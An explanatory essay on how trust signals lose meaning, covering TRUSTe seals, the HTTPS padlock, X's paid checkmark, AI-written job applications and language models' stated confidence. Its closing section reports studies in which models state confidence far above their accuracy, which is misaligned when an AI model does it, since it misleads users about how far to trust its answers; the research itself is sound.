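TRUSTe was the best-known organisation certifying websites in the early years of online shopping. Approved sites paid up to $7,999 a year to show its seal, typically on the pages where customers registered or paid. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal. Members had to publish a privacy policy saying what personal information they collected and how they used it, and had to accept complaints through TRUSTe. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, endorsed this kind of private certification as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

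By Bayes' rule, a seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites carry it at a higher rate than untrustworthy ones. This is usually hard to test, because if people could tell the two apart, nobody would need a seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested it by comparing certifiers' membership lists with the records of SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited and tested websites. The comparison covered about half a million of the most popular sites, as ranked by a large US internet provider. One SiteAdvisor program entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. Another downloaded the programs a site offered, installed each on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Others looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on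 SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe had certified about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. The seal was therefore evidence against a site, though the absolute difference was small. About one in 18 certified sites was untrustworthy, compared with about one in 40 sites overall. Visitors were unlikely to notice the problem from their own experience, partly because most certified sites were trustworthy.

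Popular sites might be both safer and more likely to seek a seal, so Edelman controlled for traffic, and also for whether an address ended in .com or .org. The seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness. He also considered that TRUSTe's members tend to run elaborate sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways than a simple page. When he kept only sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms, the association was weaker but still statistically significant.

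### Why bad sites bought the seal

TRUSTe earned a fee only from sites it certified, so in the short run strictness reduced its income. Its rules added little to members' existing obligations. Members had to let people unsubscribe from emails, which federal law already required, and encrypt credit card numbers, which the card networks already required. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves and, after certification, on complaints from users. Edelman cites only two revoked certifications in its first ten years, and notes that TRUSTe had not found that any of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

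Weak checks let bad sites get the seal. Edelman explains why they were more likely to have it than good sites by adverse selection, in which the worse candidates are the ones most drawn to an offer. Suppose the seal costs $8,000 a year and persuades 1,000 more visitors to register. An honest site that earns $5 from each registration loses $3,000 by buying it. A site that also sells each visitor's email address for another $5 gains $2,000. Schooling was easier for Spence's able students than for the others, but every site pays the same fee for the seal, and the dishonest site gains more from it. Keeping such sites out would have required a real examination of applicants.

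Some members were flagrant offenders. Maxmoolah offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of offers from its partners, and an email address given to it in a test received 485 emails a week. Direct Revenue made advertising software known for installing itself without consent and resisting removal.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when he first posted the study that September. It wrote that 12% of applicants on average failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had first had to change its policies, practices or website. It called SiteAdvisor a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It also said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, while an accreditation programme like its own would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". Edelman had singled out four certified sites. TRUSTe said that two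 had left the programme, that FunWebProducts had never belonged to it and was on the member list because of a database error, and that Webhancer would have to submit its software for separate testing.

Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held its certificate for more than 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight, and that their practices had been bad throughout. He also found six near-identical sister sites of FunWebProducts on the same list. Even if all seven were listed by mistake and counted among the 50 bad sites, removing them would leave 4.7% of certified sites untrustworthy, nearly twice the rate elsewhere. The 12% figure doesn't show that the seal is reliable either. If members were worse than other sites even after TRUSTe had turned some applicants away, the applicants as a group were worse still, or TRUSTe turned away the wrong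 ones.

TRUSTe's objection about scope is stronger. Its rules put no limit on how many emails a member could send, so a site could bombard its customers, fail SiteAdvisor's test and still comply. Edelman was therefore partly measuring the gap between what the seal certified and what shoppers took it to mean. He replies that shoppers regard a seal as a general sign of good practice, and that this is what sites pay for. He also cites two researchers who scored 200 sites by hand and found that the privacy policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites. If they are right, the seal was also a poor guide to privacy, which it was meant to cover.

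A comment by Carolyn Hodge under TRUSTe's post may explain the disagreement better than the argument over data. Writing on TRUSTe's behalf, she said that Edelman's job was to weed out bad companies, while TRUSTe's was to get companies to change. That aim is legitimate and might do some good. But if an organisation admits doubtful companies in order to improve them, admission is not evidence that a company is already trustworthy. Shoppers had no way of knowing whether the seal marked a company as trustworthy or as one that TRUSTe was trying to improve.

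Untrustworthy sites obtained the trust seal through the ordinary process, without forging it. This harmed visitors who registered, bought or installed something because of the seal, as well as honest members, who had paid for a symbol that no longer set them apart.

### The stricter seal and its fate

BBBOnline, the online arm of a business association called the Better Business Bureau, ran a rival privacy seal. Applicants had to belong to one of the association's local chapters, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Three of the 287 BBBOnline-certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected from the rate among other sites. With so few cases the difference is not statistically significant, so the evidence that BBBOnline's seal was informative is much weaker than the evidence that TRUSTe's seal misled.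 The result still suggests that a more demanding certifier could avoid adverse selection.

These requirements kept BBBOnline's privacy programme small. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and closed to new ones shortly after Edelman finished a draft of the study. BBBOnline examined the roughly fifty thousand members of its reliability seal less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the holders of the privacy seal. Thorough certification is slow and expensive, and websites have little reason to pay for it if shoppers can't tell the seals apart.

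### Why a worthless seal survives

Hundreds of firms renewed their TRUSTe seals every year, although economic theory suggests that such a seal should not last. Users would learn that it means nothing and ignore it, sites would then stop paying for it, and the certifier would close. The firms were unlikely to be renewing out of habit, because a site can test whether the seal increases sales by showing it to a random half of its visitors. Other researchers had found that merchants with seals on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers.

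Edelman offers two explanations. One is that some users are naive and never learn. There needn't be many of them, since the site that sells addresses in the example above breaks even with 800 extra registrations a year, or one visitor in 125 if it has 100,000 visitors. The other is that some users learn slowly and judge the seal by the sites that carried it in earlier years. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies that wanted to avoid regulation of their privacy practices. Their good conduct gave the seal its reputation, and doubtful sites could profit from it until users learned better.

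Slow learning, unlike naivety alone, predicts that the quality of members should fall over time. Edelman tested this with old member lists from the Internet Archive. SiteAdvisor later rated none of TRUSTe's 1998 members (28 in January, 61 in July) untrustworthy. The share rated untrustworthy was 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000, 2.6% in January 2002 and 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. The 3.4% isn't directly comparable with the 5.4% for the 924 members in the sample of popular sites, because it comes from a longer list.

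The trend fits the prediction, but the method may exaggerate it. Edelman had to assume that a site that was bad when tested had always been bad, and could not count a bad early member against the early lists if it had closed before SiteAdvisor existed. Still, the account explains how a signal can keep earning money after it stops being informative. Twitter's checkmark later followed a similar course more quickly.

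### The padlock that meant what it showed

For most of the web's history, browsers showed a small padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, a protocol that encrypts traffic between the browser and the site so that nobody in between can read or alter it. The browser checked the encryption itself, so the padlock was a reliable sign that the connection was secure, but it didn't show whether the site was honest. A thief could use HTTPS on a copy of a bank's website, and the padlock would still appear because the victim's password was encrypted on its way to the thief.

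von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 American users of Chrome, Google's browser, on what the padlock meant to them. Only 11% chose connection security and nothing else. Another 59% chose it along with other promises, for instance that the site was safe to enter data on, and 30% expected only things the padlock does not cover, such as protection from phishing, the practice of luring people to fake sites to steal their details. Google later publicised the 11% figure, which on its own makes users sound more ignorant than they were. Seven in ten knew that the padlock had to do with the connection. Their mistake was to add to it.

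Google researchers showed each participant a mock-up of the same unfamiliar but legitimate online shop with a padlock, a neutral icon of the kind used for settings, or no icon. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably go on with their order, compared with 53% with the neutral icon and 50% with no icon. Among those who mentioned the padlock when explaining their judgement, 88% of the people who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

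The researchers warn that people taking a survey may study an icon they would overlook while shopping. They describe an older experiment on simulated online banking in which every participant entered a password even after the padlock had disappeared. In another experiment, people clicked on more phishing links or entered more passwords when signs of HTTPS were present. Both results could hold if users feel reassured when they see a padlock but don't notice when it is missing. People make the same error when they trust an assistant's confident answers more but don't trust its hedged answers less.

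### How phishing sites caught up

"Look for the lock" was once reasonable advice, even though the browser padlock shows only that a connection is encrypted. Encryption took some effort to set up and most phishing sites didn't use it, so a site with a padlock was less likely to be fraudulent. Then encryption became easy to set up. Let's Encrypt, a service that issues free certificates for HTTPS, had issued about 1.7 million when it left its trial phase in April 2016, and it passed 100 million within fourteen months, according to Cyclonis' *The Green Padlock Icon in the URL Bar*.

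Krebs on Security (2018) reported that the security company PhishLabs found a padlock on 25% of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2017, 35% in the second quarter of 2018 and 49% in the third. Around then, just over half of the million most popular websites had moved to HTTPS. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a padlock was by then about as common on phishing sites as on popular ones. It may have kept a little value on pages that ask for passwords, since honest banks and shops probably encrypted more often than honest blogs did. Even that value had gone by 2023, when Google said that nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS.

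Google redesigned Chrome's lock icon in 2016 because its research showed that many users misunderstood it, but in 2021 it found that only 11% of study participants knew what the lock meant. In an announcement quoted in Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023), the company called the misunderstanding "not harmless" and said that Chrome would drop the lock that September. Bitdefender reported that a neutral settings icon replaced it partly to show that security should be the default. Browsers had meanwhile begun to label unencrypted pages as not secure, which is more useful to users once almost every site encrypts its traffic.

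The replacement may not have corrected the misreading. In the survey, von Zezschwitz and colleagues also showed people the panel that opens behind the icon, which includes a message that the connection is secure. Among those who had remarked on the missing padlock, the share willing to continue with their order rose from 17% to 78%. The researchers took this as a reason to direct users to the panel, which has room for fuller wording. But the panel gives no more information about the shop's honesty than the padlock did, so people who buy because of it may be making the same mistake.

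Users misread the padlock as a sign that a site was honest, and thieves exploited the mistake, though nobody had faked the icon or changed its meaning. The victims of phishing lost the most. Some honest shops without encryption presumably lost customers too. The survey suggests that honest shops with encryption might also have lost customers after the icon disappeared, until people got used to its absence.

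### From vetted accounts to paying ones

Twitter introduced its "Verified Account" badge, a white tick on a blue ribbon, in June 2009 because impostors were posing as celebrities. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025), well-known people and organisations applied for the badge, and Twitter confirmed their identity and notability, contacting them if necessary. The badge meant that the account belonged to the person or body it was named after, not that its posts were true. It was reliable because Twitter checked before granting it.

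Elon Musk, who disliked what he called Twitter's "lords & peasants system", took over the company in October 2022. On 9 November it began selling the blue checkmark as part of a $7.99 monthly subscription. Subscribers promptly impersonated Donald Trump, the basketball player LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly, and Twitter suspended sales after two days. Sales resumed in December for accounts at least 90 days old with a confirmed phone number. In March 2023 Twitter announced that holders of the old checkmark would lose it unless they subscribed, and in July the network became X.

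X still makes some checks. Software compares applicants' names and pictures with those of existing badge holders, and staff look for signs of impersonation. The Commission used X's figures for applications and reviewers to calculate that each review took 53 to 79 seconds on average, assuming that reviewers did nothing else for 40 to 60 hours a week. Since 2023 X has also offered to check a subscriber's government identity document, but the badge does not depend on it. A user who clicks on the badge reads that the account "is verified" or, if the holder has shown a document, "has been ID verified", so only a small difference in wording shows whether the holder has proved their identity. X also replaced its requirement that an account be authentic with one that it be "non-deceptive", which allows badges for invented characters, such as an account the Commission cited in the name of Donald Duck.

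The badge's appearance hardly changed. To find out what it now means, a reader has to open the account's page, click on the badge and follow a link in the window that appears. The Commission cites a survey by Princeton researchers in which more than half of the respondents believed the badge still required proof of identity. Older people and those with less digital experience were modestly more likely to believe this. The survey was done in the first months of the new system, so some respondents may have learned of the change since.

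A fee offers some protection. Badges for 10,000 fake accounts used to spread spam would cost about $80,000 a month, and X said that ranking subscribers' posts higher would reduce the visibility of scams, spam and bots. But the fee only deters people who expect to earn very little from each account. A swindler who takes $500 from one victim has covered five years of subscription and also gets the higher ranking. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, wrote that scammers could "rent" the badge from $3 a month.

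X's badge became unreliable because the company dropped its checks but kept the symbol, not because it charged money. Meta also sells a badge to Facebook and Instagram users, but they have to show an official photo ID to get it. Readers could have gone on interpreting X's badge as before if the company had added a price and kept its checks, and a new symbol would at least have alerted them to the change. Instead, paying customers benefited from the trust that Twitter had built up over 13 years of vetting, much as TRUSTe's later members benefited from the conduct of the first.

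### The European Commission's decision and X's appeal

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in the first decision of its kind. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* breaks the fine down by breach: €45 million for the checkmark, €40 million for denying researchers access to public data and €35 million for the poor state of X's advertisement archive. The Act forbids interfaces that deceive users, though it does not require platforms to verify anyone. According to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025), the Commission held that a platform may not claim to have verified people when it has not.

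X had argued, among other things, that the law gave it no clear guidance, that users generally knew the badge's new meaning, that the survey proved little, and that Twitter's old programme had its own shortcomings. The last argument is partly fair. Under the old rules, many people already took the badge as a sign of importance or credibility, which Twitter had never checked. Somewhat like the padlock, the badge led people to infer more than it certified, even while it was honest. The claim that users generally knew the new meaning is harder to accept. In a risk assessment of August 2023, X itself wrote that some users might mistakenly think it had verified subscribers' identities, and it told the Commission that it had not researched or tested how users understood the badge. Twitter employees had also written a long document before the launch warning of confusion and impersonation.

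American critics have treated the whole fine as an attack on free speech. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the decision in January 2026. Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026) reports that they cited the Donald Duck account as an example of the Commission's overreach. The account is a weak example of deception, since it would mislead hardly anyone, and the Commission conceded that in such cases it might be obvious that the badge meant something different. But the Commission worried that the same lenient rules let a foreign government's agent pose as an ordinary citizen. X could meet the objection to the checkmark by changing a label, without removing any posts.

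X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026. The Christian Post's *X challenges $140M fine under Europe's free speech censorship law* quotes X's complaint of an "incomplete and superficial investigation" and of breaches of its right to defend itself. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support the appeal, and that the Commission responded that it was ready to defend its decision in court.

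In March 2026 a Commission spokesman said that X had submitted remedies for the checkmark, but gave no details, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026). It is unclear whether the Commission accepted them. In July it announced that it had accepted a plan from X, but the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes only measures on advertisements and researchers' access. The Spanish broadcaster Telecinco reported in *Bruselas da por buenos los cambios de Musk en la marca azul* (2026) that the Commission had accepted the changes to the checkmark as well. BEUC wrote that summer that the badge still looked as it had on Twitter.

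The checkmark became misleading because X changed its meaning, not because anyone forged it. People who had read it correctly for years, and kept reading it the same way, were wrong overnight. This harmed the public figures and companies whom impostors impersonated, and the readers who believed the impostors. It also harmed well-known people who declined to pay for the badge, because its absence could now make the real account look like the fake one.

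## Cover letters after ChatGPT

Nobody vets cover letters the way Twitter once vetted accounts, but employers could still learn something from a good one. Writing it took time and thought, which abler applicants found easier or more worthwhile, as with schooling in Spence's model. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, can write such a letter for anyone in seconds. The freelance marketplace Freelancer.com recorded nearly every click, so economists could study the same signal before and after it became easy to produce.

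### What employers would pay for a tailored application

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and freelancers around the world apply with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that around 60 applications can arrive within a few minutes, so employers value any information beyond the price.

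The researchers measured how closely each proposal was tailored to the job by having a language model answer nine questions about it and score each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the post and understood how complex the task was. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English and evidence of relevant experience. The tailoring scores counted double, but were set to zero if the applicant had sent almost the same text to another employer. In a small test, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

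Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) on how well a proposal was tailored to the job post helped a freelancer as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was about $150. Employers paid more for tailoring but nothing detectable for general writing quality. The same freelancer usually scored higher on proposals that took longer, and among freelancers who won jobs, those with higher scores more often finished with a five-star rating. Freelancers spent only about a minute and a half on average between opening a post and applying, but that effort helped separate those who had read the post from those who pasted in old text.

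In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that wrote the proposal for them. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 on the 18-point scale, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and those that freelancers spent longer on scored lower. By spring 2024 employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring at only $14.85, and the score no longer predicted five-star work. Time spent on the application still did, but employers cannot see it. Scores varied more than before, but employers paid less for the differences because those differences now revealed little about the applicant. Employers still paid something for tailoring, perhaps because some had not yet adjusted, or because the score still predicted good work but too weakly to detect among the 1,659 hires in that part of the data.

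### A simulated market without written signals

These figures don't show whether abler people lost work, because the researchers cannot observe ability directly, and language models changed the coding itself as well as the applications. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. Each freelancer has an ability $a$ and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and an amount of effort $e$ to put into the proposal. The effort costs

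$$C(e;a)=\frac{e^2}{2\exp(a)}$$

so it is cheaper for abler people. More effort raises the score, with some luck, and employers choose by price, score and visible features such as past ratings. The researchers estimated from real hiring decisions how price and effort changed the chance of winning a job, and then worked backwards. If one freelancer spent three minutes where another with the same prospects spent twenty seconds, the model infers that effort was cheaper for the first, who must therefore be abler. By this measure, the correlation between score and ability was 0.55, while visible features accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability.

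They then simulated the same market with free writing and uninformative proposals, so that employers had only prices and visible features to go by.

| Result | Change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Value to employers of one standard deviation of tailoring | $25.67 to $14.85 | Estimated from real hiring decisions |
| Average proposal score | 5.2 to 7.5 | Observed |
| Link between score and five-star work | Clear, then undetectable | Observed |
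| How often employers hire the ablest fifth | Down 19% | Simulated |
| How often employers hire the least able fifth | Up 14% | Simulated |
| Average wage | Down 5% | Simulated |
| Freelancers' total benefit from the market | Down 4% | Simulated |
| Employers' total benefit | Up by less than 1% | Simulated |

Able freelancers with high costs lose the most, with 24% fewer hires, because they cannot compete on price. Abler freelancers in this market tend to have somewhat higher costs, so competition on price favours the less able. Freelancers as a group are worse off, even after counting the time they save on writing. Employers hire less able freelancers but pay them less, so they end up about as well off as before.

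The simulation probably overstates the loss up to 2024, because it removes the signal entirely, while employers that year still valued tailoring more than half as much as before. It also treats effort as the sign of ability, so a skilled programmer who finds writing in English laborious would look less able in the model than they are. The simulation therefore cannot measure what such a person gains from AI help.

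### What employers relied on instead

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the first five months of Freelancer.com's writing tool, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. They measured tailoring more simply, by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. After the tool arrived, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. This evidence is only partly independent of Galdin and Silbert's because the data come from the same site, but it shows that the decline does not depend on one way of scoring proposals.

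Employers could not see who had used the tool. The link with callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with it and by 36% for letters written without it. Some applicants in the second group may have used ChatGPT directly, which the researchers could not observe, but others presumably wrote their own letters as before and got less credit for them.

Employers who had hired on the site before cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, and newer employers cut it by a little over a quarter. Both groups adjusted within months, while TRUSTe's seal kept attracting shoppers for years. Employers turned to past work and reviews, and the link between a freelancer's reputation score and callbacks grew by 22%. Reviews are harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers have none. In Galdin and Silbert's data from after ChatGPT's release, 84% of applicants had never won a job on the site.

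Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled, the share that freelancers completed, or wages. The wage result fits poorly with the simulated 5% fall. The switch to reputation may have made up for part of the lost information, and five months may be too short for wages to move. These results also don't show who got the jobs. Completion rates are a weak test of how well employers hired, because less able freelancers could use language models to finish the work as well as to write proposals.

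### Two experiments with recruiters

Freelancers collect reviews from a series of short jobs, but someone applying for a first permanent job has little to show apart from a CV and a letter. Dutch employers still screen mainly on these. According to *AI maakt solliciteren makkelijker, maar matching moeilijker* (Wicker, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2026), 94% use CVs and 80% use cover letters.

*Labor Market Signals*, by the same four Tilburg University economists (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues), reports two experiments on cover letters. In the first, 137 students in their last semester had an hour to write a letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The researchers let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT and blocked it for the rest. Two recruiters from the firm then graded each letter without knowing about the experiment.

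ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.22 standard deviations, and by 0.32 near the bottom of the range, so the weakest letters improved most. But recruiters were not noticeably more willing to interview the applicants. ChatGPT mainly improved the opening and closing paragraphs, while recruiters' willingness to interview depended most on how well the letter explained the applicant's motivation and on its layout and clarity. ChatGPT cut grammatical errors by more than a third but also made the letters harder to read, with longer words. The statistical evidence for the higher grades is fairly weak, and an experiment of this size could miss a modest effect on interviews. The students used the free version of ChatGPT from spring 2024, which was much weaker than current assistants and may have been worse at writing about personal motives.

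In the second experiment, 401 recruiters each graded five letters from a set of twelve that the students had written. The researchers told one group nothing about ChatGPT, told another that some applicants had used it, and told a third which letters it had helped with. Recruiters in the second group guessed whether ChatGPT had helped with each letter and were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

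Recruiters who knew which letters had AI help did not mark those letters down. They rated good letters written without help higher than the second group did, and were more willing to interview the people who wrote them. The first group, who heard nothing about ChatGPT, rated the good unaided letters almost as highly as the recruiters who knew the writers had had no help. It therefore seems that general suspicion lowered recruiters' opinion of good unaided letters and certainty restored it. However, the set contained only two unaided letters from the top third, so the result may partly reflect those particular letters.

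### The loss to people who write their own letters

Suppose AI can make a letter that deserves a 4 look like a 6. An employer who sees a 6 cannot tell whether the applicant wrote it alone. If genuine and AI-improved letters are equally common at that grade, the employer's best estimate is 5. That estimate is right on average, but it underrates the applicant who wrote a genuine 6, whose letter and ability are the same as before. Trying harder helps that applicant only if the extra effort produces something AI cannot copy.

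Much of the harm from TRUSTe's seal and X's checkmark fell on people who kept trusting them. Employers who discount cover letters avoid that harm, but they can no longer pick out able applicants. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, able applicants are hired less often as a result.

Abbas Nejad and colleagues model a similar mechanism across a whole labour market, where AI improves weak letters most but keeps AI-assisted letters in their original order. Employers match applicants to jobs less well, and output falls by up to 0.8%. The loss is largest when about 80% of applicants use AI, and about half as large when half of them do. It disappears when everyone uses AI, because employers then know, for example, that every letter that looks like a 6 would have been a 4 without AI.

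That comforting result depends on AI preserving the ranking of the letters and on employers noticing the smaller differences that remain. Galdin and Silbert's simulation instead assumes that employers learn nothing from letters once writing them takes no effort. The evidence from Freelancer.com seems closer to their assumption, because people who spent more time on AI-written proposals got lower scores, which suggests that the tool scrambled the ranking as well as narrowing the gaps.

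### How far help for poor writers makes up for it

Even when cover letters were an honest signal, they undersold able people who wrote badly. Before ChatGPT, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton gave job seekers on an online platform a tool that corrected spelling and grammar. According to Cui and colleagues, it helped applicants get work without making employers less satisfied. Abbas Nejad and colleagues attribute the difference from ChatGPT to the kind of help each tool gives. The older tool tidied up applicants' own writing, which made their ability easier to see, whereas ChatGPT can also supply the content.

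Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, work out when AI help makes a letter more informative. In their model the quality of a letter is

$$s=a+e_n+e_g+\varepsilon$$

where $a$ is effort, $e_n$ is the writer's expertise, $e_g$ is the boost from AI and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The model predicts the same effort from everyone, so effort doesn't affect the comparison between applicants. What matters is whether experts get a bigger boost than other people.

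Suppose that expertise and noise vary equally between applicants, and the boost varies half as much. Without AI, the letter accounts for 50% of the variation in expertise. With AI, the share depends on how the boost relates to expertise:

| Correlation between boost and expertise | Share of variation in expertise that the letter accounts for |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (AI helps the less expert more) | 32% |
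| 0 (AI helps both equally on average) | 44% |
| 0.5 (AI helps experts more) | 57% |

Even a boost unrelated to expertise makes the letter less informative, because it adds noise. In this example, the letter becomes more informative than before only if the correlation between the boost and expertise is above about 0.22, so it isn't enough for AI to help able people slightly more.

Cowgill and colleagues then had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, and asked evaluators to judge the writers' expertise, which the researchers already knew. ChatGPT made the evaluators' judgements 4–9% less accurate overall, and evaluators asked 6–9% more often for costlier evidence, such as background investigations. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts considerably more than non-experts, and evaluators judged this group more accurately.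 The overall figure includes these writers, so in this experiment the gain in accuracy for them did not make up for the loss elsewhere.

Weaker writers probably had less to gain on Freelancer.com. Before ChatGPT, employers there paid no detectable premium for good general writing, so imperfect English had probably hurt applicants little. After the tool arrived, tailoring increased more in weaker writers' letters than in stronger writers', but Cui and colleagues found only fragile evidence that access to it brought more callbacks. Together with the Tilburg result on interviews, this suggests that AI often improves poor writers' letters without much improving their chances.

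Employers can look for evidence that AI cannot produce so easily. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) suggests that evaluations that prohibit AI may restore a signal's value, and Galdin and Silbert propose short trial contracts that let employers judge people on the job. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to look beyond the letter. In its model, no screening rule can keep extracting useful information from applicants' reports as applicants differ more and more in how well they can manipulate them. Tests and trials cost more than reading a letter, so an employer with sixty applicants still needs a cheap way to decide whom to test. If that employer goes by past reviews, a capable newcomer may never be tested.

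## How well a language model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy

A language model can state 90% confidence as easily as 60%, so whether the figure is informative depends on how the developer trained the model and how the product obtains the number. Such a figure looks like a better signal than a well-written letter because it refers directly to what the user wants to know.

### Four sources of a confidence figure

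A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and converts the scores into probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probability of each letter at the point where the model answers. These probabilities are often too extreme, so researchers adjust them on questions with known answers, commonly by dividing every logit $\ell_i$ by the same number $T$:

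$$p_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

If a model gives two options 90% and 10%, a $T$ of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%.

Many companies do not reveal token probabilities. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that these probabilities are also less informative once a model has reasoned in writing. If the reasoning ends by naming option C, the model will almost certainly write C next, however poor the reasoning was.

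A researcher can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counting how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers name Paris and two name Lyon, agreement is 80%. With longer answers, the researcher first groups those that mean the same thing, and can summarise the split as semantic entropy, $-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Semantic entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree, 0.50 for the eight–two split and 0.69 for an even split between two answers. This method needs no access to the model's workings, but each estimate requires running the model several times.

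The simplest way to measure a language model's confidence in an answer is to ask for it, and the model's reply is its stated confidence. The request can come with the question or after the model has answered, and it can ask for a number, a label such as "fairly confident", or a choice between answering and declining to answer. This works with any product that accepts text, so it is often the only method available to outsiders.

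The last source is the model's internal activity. As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers use the activations from many questions to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the model's answer will be right. They need access to the model itself, and they have to make sure the probe is not using a shortcut. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. On factual questions, the probes succeeded very early in the model's processing. But in nine of eleven cases, a classifier that used only the words of the question did as well as these early probes, so the probes may have learned only which questions look hard.

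### What the figures from current models are worth

In August 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and stated a probability of at least 50% that it could settle each one. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, then had the same model family work on them for almost three weeks. They excluded problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The forecasts averaged 61.7%, which implied about 54 successes. The model settled nine (10.3%), and a proof checker confirmed the arguments.

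| Forecast | Problems | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

The model's forecasts were very poor as probabilities, and a flat forecast of 50% for every problem would have scored better. But they did help to rank the problems, with an AUC of 0.71. The model settled four of the 17 problems it had put at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict success.

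Part of the gap may come from how the problems were selected. A noisy forecaster that keeps only the problems it rates above 50% will keep many that it overestimated, even if its forecasts are right on average over all open problems. The AUC is also imprecise because there were only nine successes, some of which used the same method.

The gap is smaller on office work. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six leading models 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, three times each. When the models received only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at 90 or more on all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5, and 83% were right. A user could hardly have told from these ratings which answers to check. In the same condition, the ratings from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 varied more. The answers it rated 90 or more had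 an average confidence of 94.5 and were right 95% of the time, while the 20 it rated in the 80s were right 65% of the time.

In the other condition, Sánchez buried the relevant documents among many others. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence below 90 only five times, and only one of those five answers was right. Its rare low figures were therefore worth heeding. The scoring marked some correct answers wrong because of their form, so the models were probably somewhat less overconfident than measured.

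Newer models also differ widely in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. In *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), twelve models analysed decades of satellite data and rated their confidence in each conclusion. The AUC ranged from 0.63 for Qwen 3.7 Flash to 0.85 for GPT-6.1 Terra, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both at 0.79. Mapping a change from the images was harder than computing it from the data. On the mapping questions, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell by 13.5 points and its stated confidence by 11. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by 25.7 points and its confidence by 3, and it never declined a question that had an answer.

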